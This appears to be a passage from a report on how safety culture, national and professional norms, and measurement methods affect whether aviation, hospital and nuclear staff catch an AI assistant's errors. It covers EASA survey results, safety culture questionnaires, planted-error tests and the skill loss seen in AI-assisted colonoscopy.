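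A supplier that tests its assistant only in English could miss both differences. To find them, it could give native speakers the same right and wrong answers in each language, with hedged and confident wording, and count how many they accept. Multinational crews are a further complication because two people may interpret the same English sentence as expressing different amounts of doubt.

The assistant's manner could also suit some teams better than others. If a captain continues an unstable approach and his first officer is too deferential to stop him, an assistant that displays "you may wish to consider a go-around" might have no more influence than the first officer of Flight 812 had. A blunt "go around" could give a deferential first officer something to repeat, but if the advice is wrong, she may find it as hard to contradict as the captain. In a team that argues freely, bluntness may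 do less harm, though some people might find it irritating and switch the assistant off.

There is very little evidence on which tone an assistant should use with users of different nationalities. To find out, researchers would have to give real crews in several countries the same advice in different tones, make some of it wrong, and count both the errors the crews catch and the good advice they reject. Until somebody does this, adjusting an assistant's tone to its users' nationality would mean relying on stereotypes.

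Aviation has a more promising model in its standard phraseology, which gives pilots and controllers fixed words with agreed meanings. An assistant could similarly use a few fixed labels, such as "two matching records found" or "no record found". De Marchi warns that phraseology leaves gaps caused by accent, tone and workload, so the labels would need testing too. With them, the engineer would at least know what the assistant had found, whichever language she speaks at home.

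### Professional norms

People also learn from their profession how to treat a machine. Peksatici (2018) explains in *CRM and Cultural Differences Among Cockpit Crew in Turkey* that members of a profession tend to adopt the values of their peers and predecessors. These values can include opinions about equipment the members have never used.

*Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a draft from Hutchins's group, reports interviews with pilots at a US airline who had begun training on a highly automated Airbus but had not yet flown it. Pilots with and without experience of automated aircraft voiced the same concerns, for example that the automation does everything and a pilot's skills then erode. At another airline, 562 pilots answered questions from a 1989 survey much as pilots had ten years earlier, despite having more experience of automation.

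The researchers concluded that such surveys partly record beliefs that pilots share as a profession. They used the interviews to predict whether pilots would agree on each of ten statements or divide into two groups, and were right about nine. This was not a strict test, because they had already seen the survey results. Their explanation does fit Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt's finding that the kind of aircraft made little difference to pilots' answers. A plant that surveys its engineers before buying an AI assistant may likewise learn much more about what engineers tell each other about AI than about how they will use the assistant.

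*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the results of a survey by EASA, the European aviation regulator, that closed in January 2024. In it, 231 aviation professionals rated eight hypothetical uses of AI from 1 to 7 for comfort, trust and acceptance. The table gives the average of the three ratings for each use.

| Scenario | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI allocates airport terminals to airlines | 4.88 |
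| A controller works in a team with AI | 4.71 |
| AI assigns airline crew to flights, using personal data | 4.56 |
| AI automatically breaks off a landing (a go-around) | 4.46 |
| AI recognises speech in voice communications | 4.43 |
| AI inspects an aircraft's structure | 4.36 |
| AI monitors a lone pilot's body for signs of workload | 4.18 |
| AI replaces a controller's role, with a risk of lost skills | Lowest of the eight (comfort 3.62) |

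On a scale from 1 to 7, acceptance averaged 4.34, comfort 4.58 and trust 4.28. The mean of all three ratings was 4.4, which Aerospace Testing International incorrectly called the level of acceptance. It described the profession as "cautiously optimistic", but since the midpoint of the scale is 4, respondents were on average only slightly favourable.

Respondents were also more divided than the averages suggest. Half of those who answered would accept the automatic go-around to some degree, 34 percent would not, and 16 percent had no opinion. Opinions on the aircraft inspection were split in nearly the same way. Altogether, 171 of the 231 respondents (74 percent) rejected at least one scenario, although Berlenga rounds this to two thirds. An airline that planned for the average professional would be planning for views that fairly few of its staff hold.

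People who rejected a scenario explained why, and Berlenga divided their explanations into 2,395 points. About 30 percent concerned the AI system, such as its performance and the need for human oversight. Another 28 percent concerned effects on people, 11 percent the use of data and 6 percent aviation safety. When asked what would make the body monitoring acceptable, one person wrote, "Nothing. Would quit job".

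Many of the concerns about people were about blame. In the inspection scenario, a drone scans the aircraft and the AI shows a green, amber or red light, but a maintenance expert still has to certify the aircraft as fit to fly. Of 105 points about the effect on people, 47 were about who is responsible for what, or whether the expert should answer for the AI's check at all. In the survey question on who should be accountable for a system that works in a team with a human, the deploying organisation came first with 39 percent and the end user last with 6 percent. Courts and employers may disagree, and an expert who expects to be blamed has a reason to reject correct green lights.

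The survey is a limited guide to professional norms. EASA circulated it partly through its own AI community, and 76 percent of respondents worked directly with AI, so it probably missed people with little interest in the subject. It combined people from different technical fields and asked everyone to imagine being the pilot, the maintenance expert or the controller, so mechanics' ratings of the go-around are mixed with those of pilots. OGHFA's *Socio-Culture*, a briefing note from a human factors guide for aircraft operators, treats pilots, maintenance engineers and cabin crew as groups that can each have their own culture. EASA's respondent profile also omits nationality, so readers cannot separate national from professional differences in the results. AI has also changed a great deal since January 2024, and opinions may have changed as well.

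### Reusing an assessment elsewhere

Suppose a hospital in one country assesses an assistant and finds that its nurses catch most of the assistant's errors. A hospital in another country buys the same version and relies on the first hospital's assessment. Tests of the software alone may still apply if the language, patient records and task are the same, but the second hospital's nurses may catch a different share of the errors.

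The earlier made-up example shows how much such differences could matter. An assistant with a 2 percent error rate makes 20 errors in 1,000 answers. If staff check 90 percent of the answers and catch 80 percent of the errors in those they check, about six errors go uncaught. Suppose staff at the second hospital use the same assistant but check only half the answers, because they think it rude to question a system that the chief physician chose. Twelve errors then go uncaught. If they instead check as often as the first hospital but misread the assistant's hedging, and so catch only 40 percent of the errors in the answers they check, about 13 go uncaught. With both problems, 16 go uncaught.

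Incident reports could hide the difference. If nurses at the second hospital fear punishment, they may report fewer errors than nurses at the first, and the assistant will appear safer at the second. The first hospital's reporting policy may also need changes to work at the second. In *Crossing Cultures* (Werfelman, 2015), the human factors expert Ron Frey argues that helicopter operators must consider cultural differences when they adapt parts of a just culture for use around the world.

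Moving an assistant to another profession can change the conditions of its use even more than moving it to another country. An assistant tested with two pilots who cross-check each other might later be used by an emergency dispatcher who works alone while talking to a caller. An assessor might notice that the dispatcher comes from the same country as the pilots but overlook that the dispatcher has no second person to cross-check with.

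The opposite mistake is to assume that a foreign site will do worse because of its country's power distance score. Its staff may check more carefully than those at the original site, and extra restrictions would then slow work without preventing much harm. It would be better to give the staff a set of realistic answers, some of them wrong, and see how many errors they catch and whether they report them to anyone senior. The test should happen during normal work if possible, because people who know they are being tested tend to check more than usual.

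## How safety culture is measured

An organisation can ask or test its staff to find out whether they will catch an AI assistant's errors. HROs have asked their staff about safety for decades, mostly with questionnaires. A questionnaire on its own measures safety climate, even when it is labelled a "culture" questionnaire. Researchers have run most of the tests of how people handle a machine's errors, but an organisation can run its own.

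### The EUROCONTROL questionnaire

EUROCONTROL developed its Safety Culture Questionnaire after the collisions at Linate and over Überlingen. It worked first with the University of Aberdeen and later with the London School of Economics, according to LSE's *Measuring and improving safety culture in the aviation industry*. Air traffic organisations in 33 European states have used the questionnaire, most of them more than once. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* describes a version with 48 questions on eight dimensions:

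- how seriously managers take safety
- how seriously colleagues take it
- whether staff work together and have a say in safety matters
- whether people report incidents and expect fair treatment when they do
- how well information and lessons spread
- how the organisation deals with risks
- whether it has enough people and suitable equipment
- how good its training and written procedures are

*Learning Curve* (Kirwan, Reader and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer version with about 55 questions and up to three more dimensions: fatigue, speaking up and perceived organisational support. Staff rate each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Everyone answers a general section, while controllers, technicians and engineers also answer an operational one.

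The survey stays open for about a month. Answers go directly to a third party, typically a university, which analyses them behind a firewall so that neither EUROCONTROL nor the employer sees the raw data. The analysts plot a score for each dimension, then hold workshops where people who do similar work discuss the results. The whole process takes six months to a year.

Some air traffic organisations consider the workshops the most valuable part, because the same score can have several explanations. A neutral answer may mean that the respondent is unsure, that the statement does not apply to her job, or that she would rather not say. Some people remain cautious even when the survey is anonymous. If 40 percent of controllers neither agree nor disagree that they can report a mistake without punishment, that figure does not show how many are afraid. At easyJet, the survey identified fatigue as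 a problem, and the workshops linked it to how flexible the rosters were.

Researchers have validated the questionnaire, and *Safety sans Frontières*, by Reader, Noort and colleagues, examined whether it measures safety culture reliably in 17 European countries. Such validation mostly tests whether the questions measure the intended dimensions consistently. It does not show that an organisation with high scores will have fewer accidents.

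### Hospital, nuclear and "ladder" instruments

Hospitals often use a survey from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Its current version has 40 items grouped into 10 topics. These overlap a lot with EUROCONTROL's dimensions but also include handoffs between shifts. A hospital can compare its share of positive answers with those of other hospitals in a database. Liston and colleagues used this survey in the Irish intensive care unit.

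The nuclear industry had methods for measuring safety culture before EUROCONTROL did, and EUROCONTROL initially borrowed from them. In the United States, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations lists ten traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture, including a questioning attitude. Nuclear assessors usually combine a survey with interviews and observation.

Other instruments place an organisation on a "ladder" of maturity. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) used one with 28 items. For each item, respondents read five descriptions of a workplace in random order and chose the one most like their own. The levels ranged from "pathological", which included the statement that nothing changes after a safety report, to "generative". Concrete descriptions leave less room for misunderstanding than an agreement scale,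 but respondents took about 40 minutes to finish.

With any of these instruments, a good average can hide a weak department. Airbus surveyed only its design staff, about 2,000 of 70,000 employees, and Kirwan and colleagues warn against applying the good results to the whole company. Scores also vary with seniority. *Safety culture and power* (Tear, Reader and colleagues, 2020), a study of 13,573 air traffic staff, found that managers rated safety culture more favourably than front-line workers did. If only the control room uses an assistant, the relevant scores are the control room's.

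### What the scores predict

*How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) calls safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes, citing several meta-analyses. One of them, *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), found that safe behaviour was most strongly related to workers' safety knowledge and motivation, closely followed by safety climate.

Groups with a better safety climate tend to have fewer injuries later, but the link is fairly weak. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found an average correlation of −0.24 between a group's safety climate and its later injuries, where −1 would mean that climate predicted injuries perfectly and 0 that it did not predict them at all. If climate and injuries both follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of groups with an above-average climate will have fewer injuries than average, compared with 50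 percent if the two were unrelated.

Beus and colleagues also estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the setting. In some workplaces, therefore, a better climate might go with no fewer injuries, or even slightly more. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006) found a somewhat stronger average correlation of −0.33, but it mixed individual and group perceptions.

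Injuries can also worsen a group's safety climate, since people who see a colleague get hurt may think less of their employer's commitment to safety. So a hospital that surveys its nurses after an accident cannot treat low scores as proof of what caused the accident. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted climate better (a correlation of −0.29) than climate predicted later injuries, though the difference is very small and the two estimates rest on only 10 and 11 results.

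Climate scores also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted the injuries over a longer period, perhaps because managers, equipment or procedures changed in the meantime. Perceived management commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor. Its correlation with injuries was −0.30 and varied little between settings.

Fear can distort both survey answers and injury records. Beus and colleagues cite a US audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. If frightened staff hide their injuries but criticise the company in an anonymous survey, a poor climate will appear to be associated with few injuries. If they also hide their opinions, the company will appear to have both a good climate and a good safety record.

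These studies mostly count injuries to workers, including slips and trips. Two of the 11 results on later injuries covered only those that needed more than basic first aid. Their average correlation with safety climate was just −0.08, but two results are too few to establish that climate predicts serious injuries less well. The studies provide even less evidence about events such as a mid-air collision or a nurse following a wrong alert, which might injure no employee.

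The most relevant evidence for AI assistants comes from airlines. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues cite research by Sexton and Klinect, who found that crews with a favourable view of their safety culture caught more errors and broke fewer rules. Users of AI assistants also need to catch errors, although that research did not study errors made by AI.

### Good scores before accidents

In 2003, researchers surveyed safety culture on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. The next year, its crew lost control of a well and gas blew out. In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the incident. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, he concluded that the survey's findings were roughly the opposite of the investigators'.

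In 2013, a Dutch air force helicopter struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing, weeks after Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues had surveyed its squadron. Respondents had rated the squadron's openness highly, but the investigation found that the co-pilot had noticed the post and decided not to mention it because it seemed far enough away. The commander also saw it and changed course without telling the crew.

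A study of one squadron and one accident cannot show that good scores predict bad outcomes, despite the paper's title. Only 31 of the squadron's 76 members replied, and the researchers decided which survey item matched each of the investigators' findings. A manager who looked only at the overall results would also have missed a useful warning in the survey. The most common answer to one item, chosen by 39 percent, was that nothing changes after a safety report, and a helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years before.

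The Irish intensive care unit shows the same problem without a major accident. Staff rated patient safety highly, but none of the 16 adverse events researchers found in patients' records appeared in the hospital's reporting system. One nurse wrote that she had "been blamed for putting too many incident reports" and now avoided filing them. Staff who most feared blame may also have been the least likely to answer the survey.

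*Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* reports that staff perceptions did not always match the safety practices researchers observed. In *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, Rolfsen (2017) describes differences between questionnaires and interviews at Norway's rail administration, and suggests that questionnaires alone are not enough. The administration worked hard on improvements after the first assessment, but Rolfsen thinks these suffered from the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to fix.

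### Comparing scores between countries

*The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) analysed answers from 13,616 air traffic staff in 21 European countries. Safety culture scores were lower in countries with higher uncertainty avoidance, Hofstede's measure of discomfort with unpredictable situations. The researchers suggest that this discomfort could make people more anxious about risk, more reliant on protocols, more worried about reporting incidents and less open to other views. Tear and colleagues found that scores were also lower where power distance was higher.

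Ranking air traffic organisations by raw score would therefore tend to put those from the same countries at the bottom each time. Noort and colleagues argue that this could make it harder to find and share good practice. They propose adjusting the score for uncertainty avoidance.

Suppose an organisation in country A scores 3.6 out of 5 and one in country B scores 3.9. If organisations average 3.4 in countries with A's level of uncertainty avoidance and 4.0 in countries with B's, then the organisation in A is 0.2 above the average for its peers and the one in B is 0.1 below. Adjusting for uncertainty avoidance therefore reverses their ranking, and the managers in B might learn something from those in A.

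Whether the adjusted score is fairer depends on why the raw scores differ. If staff in country A simply answer more critically, the adjustment removes a distortion. But if they are more afraid to report incidents, which is one explanation Noort and colleagues offer, the adjustment could hide a danger. A regulator deciding whether an assistant is safe in country A needs to know how many of its errors go unreported there, even if that number is normal for the region.

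Each country has only one score for uncertainty avoidance, so the effective sample is 21 countries, however many people answered the survey. Wealth, staffing and the history of each air traffic organisation could explain some of the pattern.

### What questionnaires miss about AI assistants

EUROCONTROL's dimensions cover equipment and procedures in general. A controller may be satisfied with her radar, training and manager and still accept an assistant's advice without checking it. In *Assessing safety culture*, Wright, Canham and Watson draw on work with UK defence and rail organisations to report that attitudes can vary from one aspect of safety to another. For example, a plant may strictly enforce the wearing of hard hats while its staff do not routinely open the records an assistant cites.

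Surveys are also slow. If one takes nine months from launch to final report, the supplier may have replaced the model behind the assistant several times before managers read the results.

An employer could add questions about the assistant, such as whether staff feel able to reject its advice. The answers would help to identify fear and confusion, but they would be a poor guide to how often people check the advice, so the organisation has to measure that behaviour directly. In Mosier and colleagues' simulator experiment, pilots mispredicted their own behaviour, although they were presumably sincere.

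The simplest measure is the share of answers that users check. Software can record how often an engineer opens a cited report before she signs a work order. However, she can open a report without reading it, and if managers set a target for this number, staff can meet it that way. An organisation would learn more by choosing a few answers at random and asking the engineer what she compared them with.

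Reports of AI errors are harder to interpret, because a rise may mean the assistant has got worse or that people are more willing to report. Kirwan and colleagues describe a survey at Boeing's European research arm, which had few accidents and so collected little information about their precursors. The company responded by encouraging staff to report near misses, so a rise in reports would have been a success. A hospital can separate the two explanations by reviewing a sample of the assistant's answers, finding the errors staff noticed, and counting how many they reported.

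### Why an override rate is not enough

An override rate is the share of an assistant's recommendations that users reject. It is easy to collect but can easily be misread. In the made-up example below, an assistant gives each of two teams 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
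| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 20 | 90 |

Team B overrides 10 percent of the wrong recommendations and 10 percent of the right ones, so it would have done just as well by choosing at random which ones to override. It follows 90 wrong recommendations, while Team A follows 20. Both teams' override rates could still look ideal to a manager, because they equal the assistant's error rate.

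To tell the teams apart, reviewers have to judge whether each recommendation was right. Reviewing only the overrides would show that most of Team B's overrides were mistaken, but would miss the 90 errors the team accepted. Reviewers therefore also need a sample of accepted recommendations, and preferably should not know what the operator did. They should judge each recommendation on the information available at the time, since a patient may recover despite bad advice. They will not always agree, and might well be divided over the sepsis alert that Adam Hart refused to act on.

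### Planting known errors

Real errors may be rare, and reviewers will miss some of them. An organisation can avoid both problems by planting known errors and counting how many its staff catch. It should do this in a simulator, or in a controlled trial where somebody stops each error before it can hurt anyone.

Suppose a nuclear plant plants 60 errors and its engineers catch 45, or 75 percent. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different result, so the plant should also report a range. A common choice is the Wilson 95 percent interval, where *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96:

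interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 63 to 84 percent. If the plant repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true catch rate. With 240 errors and the same share caught, the interval would narrow to about 69 to 80 percent.

Small tests are also poor at detecting improvement. If the engineers catch 51 of 60 errors after a training course, their score has risen from 75 to 85 percent. But even if the course had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six.

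The formula is valid only if the 60 results are independent. They may not be if ten engineers each saw six errors, because a careful engineer may have caught all six and a hurried one only two. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between results from the same engineer, the 60 errors provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 57 to 87 percent. A plant would therefore learn more from 60 engineers who each see one error than from ten who each see six.

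The result also depends on which errors the testers plant. If they plant only absurd ones, such as a valve from the wrong type of reactor, staff will catch nearly all of them. A fair test includes plausible mistakes taken from past reports, as well as answers from which the testers have removed a relevant event. It also includes plenty of correct answers, because otherwise an engineer who rejected everything would score 100 percent.

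The number of correct answers to include is a compromise between realism and test length. If the real assistant is wrong 2 percent of the time, a realistic test with 60 errors would need 3,000 answers. The plant could use 300 answers instead, but then one in five would be wrong, and engineers who noticed this would become more suspicious than they are at work.

People may also check more carefully because they know someone is testing them. The plant can estimate this effect by comparing how often engineers checked answers during the test with how often they do so in its ordinary logs. Suppose they checked 90 percent of answers during the test but check only 40 percent in a normal week. If they caught errors only by checking, they caught about 83 percent of the errors in the answers they checked (75 ÷ 90). At their normal rate of checking, they would catch about 33 percent of all errors (83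 × 0.4), less than half the 75 percent they caught in the test.

A simulator can have the opposite effect and make engineers less careful, because nobody gets hurt if they make a mistake. Unannounced tests during normal work would be more realistic, but staff who feel tricked may stop trusting both the assistant and their managers. The plant could tell everyone that it will introduce errors sometime during the year, without giving dates, and promise not to use the results to discipline individuals. Helmreich and colleagues' observers made a similar promise to airline crews.

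## How an assistant changes the safety culture it enters

A catch rate measured before an assistant's launch comes from engineers who have barely worked with it. A year later, they may check its work less often or have forgotten how to do parts of the job unaided. Some of their new colleagues will never have done the job without the assistant. An assessment that relied on the old catch rate is then out of date, even if the software hasn't changed.

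In the earlier made-up example, frequent checks left about six of the better assistant's 20 errors uncaught. Suppose a plant's managers accept that assistant on condition that no more than ten errors go uncaught. The plant can later exceed this limit without any manager deciding anything. If engineers check 90 percent of answers at first and that share falls by three percentage points a month, the plant exceeds the limit in the tenth month. If the share of errors they catch in the answers they check also falls by one percentage point a month, the plant exceeds it in the eighth.

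### Three specialists and 48 statements

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, by Barry Kirwan of EUROCONTROL, describes a detailed attempt to predict such changes. Three safety culture specialists went through the 48 statements in the EUROCONTROL questionnaire and asked how an "intelligent assistant" might change the answers. They considered assistants at level 2B or above on EASA's scale, which take initiative and can negotiate with their human colleagues. One specialist, who had worked on more than 30 surveys, made the first assessment. The other two reviewed it independently, then all three met to settle their differences.

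They rated the likely effect on each statement as high, medium or low. A high rating could mean a large harm, a large benefit or both. The table shows how many high ratings there were in each of the questionnaire's eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Statements | Rated high | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' commitment to safety | 3 | 3 | High |
| Just culture and reporting | 10 | 8 | High |
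| Risk handling | 3 | 3 | High |
| Staff and equipment | 3 | 2 | Medium |
| Procedures and training | 5 | 2 | Medium |
| Communication and learning | 11 | 2 | Medium |
| Collaboration and involvement | 7 | 1 | Medium |
| Management commitment to safety | 6 | 1 | Low |

One statement about colleagues is that everyone feels personally responsible for safety. The specialists thought an assistant could weaken this feeling, since it cannot take responsibility itself and a team may not feel responsible for what it does. Another statement, on just culture, concerns whether staff who report incidents are treated fairly. An assistant that records every conversation might provide evidence against those staff. On risk handling, a nervous operator could cite the assistant's advice to justify caution, and a reckless one could keep asking until it gave him a way around the rules.

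The low rating for management commitment is only partly reassuring. The one statement in that group with a high rating was "My manager is committed to safety". The specialists feared that managers would come to prefer the assistant to people as a safety asset, because they could adjust how much it emphasised safety. *The Future Impact of Digital Assistants on Aviation Safety Culture* (Kirwan, 2023), an earlier version of the exercise, had listed management commitment among the main areas of concern. Perceived management commitment was the most dependable predictor of injuries in Beus and colleagues' meta-analysis, so even a small change in it could matter.

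### The same function can help or harm

The specialists found about as many possible benefits as concerns. Many come from the same functions, as this selection shows.

| What the assistant does | Concern | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Records what the team says and does | Staff see it as management's "snitch" and speak less openly | Investigators learn why people acted as they did |
| Questions a person's decision | Staff feel policed, or regard it as a troublemaker | Someone reconsiders an unsafe action |
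| Takes over safety tasks | Staff care less about safety | A crew gets a quick diagnosis in an emergency |
| Collects data on daily work | Developers consult the data instead of the staff | Managers discover procedures that nobody can follow |
| Learns from experienced staff | It copies their tolerance of risk | It learns how to fill gaps in the procedures |
| Stores rules and past incidents | A risk-taker uses it to find loopholes | Crews get reminders of what they have overlooked |

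Other concerns have no matching benefit. Staff may resent an assistant they expect to replace them. They may also fear prosecution for following bad advice or ignoring good advice. A pilot who fears this might agree with the assistant whenever the situation is unclear, or leave her reasoning out of an incident report. If she writes that she thought the assistant might be right but trusted her own experience, a prosecutor could use that against her.

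How an organisation sets up a function therefore strongly influences which column it falls in. Staff have much less reason to keep quiet if only the safety department can open a recording, for learning purposes, than if their line manager can search it.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* assigns safeguards to four levels of an organisation.

| Who is responsible | Main safeguards |
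|---|---|
| Chief executives and boards | Make clear that people still create safety; adopt a code of ethics for AI and a just-culture policy that covers accidents involving it; employ AI experts |
| Middle managers | Keep jobs meaningful; stop the assistant from policing staff; agree just-culture practices with unions; arrange joint training before launch; make sure safety outranks the assistant's other goals; monitor its performance |
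| Safety departments | Use the assistant's records to reconstruct incidents; write new investigation methods; compare official procedures with real work; update risk models |
| Frontline staff | Keep a genuine role in safety; use the assistant as a second pair of eyes, a source of safety information, and an aid to reporting and shift briefings |

The advice to boards has a precedent at Boeing, which added someone with experience of aviation operations to its board after the two 737 MAX accidents. Kirwan suggests that a company relying on AI should likewise avoid placing its AI experts too low in the organisation or outsourcing their work. The frontline list is less practical, because most of its items are features that a supplier would have to build. For example, a controller cannot use an assistant to check her work if her employer bought one that only answers questions.

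All of this is a forecast by three specialists, and the paper calls the results speculative. The specialists had no operational data, because no assistant at level 2B was in use in aviation. They did not work fully independently, since two of them started from the first one's assessment. In 2023 Kirwan called the exercise a "thought experiment". The forecast is a useful list of things to watch for, but the ratings are too uncertain to justify ignoring the lowest-ranked dimensions. It also applies less to an assistant such as NIVA, which answers questions and takes no initiative.

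### Trials with pilots, controllers and airport staff

The HAIKU project, which funded this work, also built prototypes and tried them with aviation staff. One prototype, a cockpit assistant for a lone pilot, uses the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance to detect a sudden shock. It then pulses a green light for about 20 seconds to pace the pilot's breathing before directing the pilot to the right instruments. In a preliminary trial with a few licensed pilots, the light seemed to help. One pilot thought it hadn't, although that pilot's physical signs settled faster.

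The researchers saw no sign that this prototype would harm safety culture, because the pilot still flew the aircraft and could switch the assistant off. They reached the same view about a prototype for tower controllers, who found it most useful when they were busy. However, if there is an accident while an optional assistant is off, investigators will ask whether it could have prevented the accident, and controllers who expect that question may feel obliged to leave it on.

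Pilots who helped design a level 2B assistant were more interested in the less independent levels, 1B and 2A, and thought those were enough. Kirwan suggests that they may have feared being replaced, but they may also have been right about how much help they needed.

These early trials were too small and too short to show how a culture changes. The plan was for about 50 pilots and controllers to use more mature prototypes in simulators, then answer the safety culture questionnaire and, if they wished, give interviews. That would provide better evidence than three specialists' opinions, but simulator sessions would still show little about habits that take months to form.

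The HAIKU project ran from September 2022 to August 2025. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, from the EU's database of research projects, lists an initial set of safety culture safeguards and a concept for crew resource management with AI among the project's results by February 2024. The project's outputs also include guidance on safety culture, which CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* says covers how to create assistants that put safety first and how to maintain people's commitment to safety culture.

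### When safety seems to be the machine's job

An assistant may slowly change a culture in three ways. First, staff may stop seeing safety as their own job. This differs from automation bias, in which a person may care a great deal about safety and still check too little. An air traffic controller who no longer feels responsible may also stop reporting hazards, warning colleagues or asking why an aircraft has descended early, even when the assistant plays no part in those tasks.

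*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* discusses Lees and Johnstone's work on "safety citizenship", their term for people's desire to keep themselves and others safe. They list seven things that can erode it, including an unclear safety role, conflict between roles, overload and job insecurity. Their explanation draws on self-determination theory, which says that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. If an assistant takes over the decisions that made a pilot feel competent, she has less reason to see safety as part of who she is.

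Participants in a 2023 debate between EUROCONTROL and the US Federal Aviation Administration placed the critical threshold at level 2B. That is plausible, but a less capable assistant could have a similar effect if managers describe it carelessly. If a hospital tells nurses that its new software "catches sepsis" when it only displays a score, the hospital suggests that catching sepsis is no longer their job.

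There is some indirect evidence for this process. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors with automation, so losing that feeling could plausibly lead to more errors. The British rail signallers are a partial counterexample, since they stayed at their posts after years of working with automation. But they knew they would have to take over during disruption, which gave them a clear task.

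The signallers' position suggests giving people something real to do. According to research on autonomous ships cited in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, passive back-up is likely to fail as the machine does more, because the people watching lose track of what it is doing. For example, a hospital could ask a nurse to examine certain patients herself before seeing their risk scores. Telling her that she "remains responsible" without giving her the time or information to act would mostly make her the person blamed when something goes wrong.

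### From Challenger to skipped checks

Even people who still feel responsible can gradually lower their standards. Normalisation of deviance occurs when people come to accept departures from a rule because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the Challenger disaster of January 1986, when the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

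Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that, for years before the Challenger launch, engineers had documented erosion in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. By then NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, and managers overruled them.

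In Vaughan's account, the managers believed the launch was safe, and they had followed their organisation's procedures to reach that conclusion. This makes the process hard to stop, because a manager who looks for people breaking rules in bad faith will not find any.

A run of good results is also weaker evidence than it feels. If *n* attempts have all gone well, the highest risk per attempt that would still give at least a 5 percent chance of such a run is

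*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Shuttles had flown 24 times without a fatal accident before Challenger's last launch. With *n* = 24, *p* is about 12 percent, so that record would not have been very surprising even if the risk had been roughly one disaster in nine flights. By the same formula, an engineer who has skipped 100 checks without harm can rule out only a risk above about 3 percent per skipped check. The formula assumes that the risk stays the same each time, but it was not the same on the cold morning of Challenger's last launch.

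With an AI assistant, the process might start with a rule that engineers open every report it cites. On a busy afternoon, one engineer opens only two of the three reports cited, and the answer turns out to be right. Soon she opens only the first, then only those that look odd. A trainee who sits beside her learns this as the normal way to work. When someone later asks for time to read all three reports, the supervisor asks what is wrong with the answer, even though engineers are meant to read the reports to find out whether anything is wrong.

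Barkett and colleagues name four mechanisms behind such drift, and each has a likely equivalent at the plant. Production pressure makes reading the reports seem like a delay. Past success gives false assurance. Structural secrecy, their term for a division of work that keeps information from the people who need it, means the manager sees signed work orders but not that reports went unopened. Independent oversight weakens if auditors come to trust the plant and count signatures instead of looking at how people check.

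Barkett and colleagues study the companies that build AI, so applying their argument to users is an inference. They also chose cases that had ended in disaster, which they acknowledge can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. However, they cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail.

Some departures from a rule are sensible. If the third report always duplicates the first, the rule wastes time and the plant should change it. A manager can check by having someone read the unopened reports for a sample of answers and count how many would have changed the decision. If none would have, and the sample is large enough, she has some grounds for relaxing the rule. Without such a check, a shortcut becomes policy merely because people have got used to it.

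### Loss of skill

An operator may also check as often as before but become worse at it. This is already a common worry in aviation. According to Aerospace Testing International, respondents to EASA's survey feared that human knowledge and abilities would decline if AI partly or completely took over tasks. The best-known measurement of such a decline comes from medicine.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish colonoscopy centres, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks suspicious growths on the live video. After that, doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

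The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

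Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. If the doctors' exposure to AI caused the fall, a hospital could give worse care whenever its software was unavailable.

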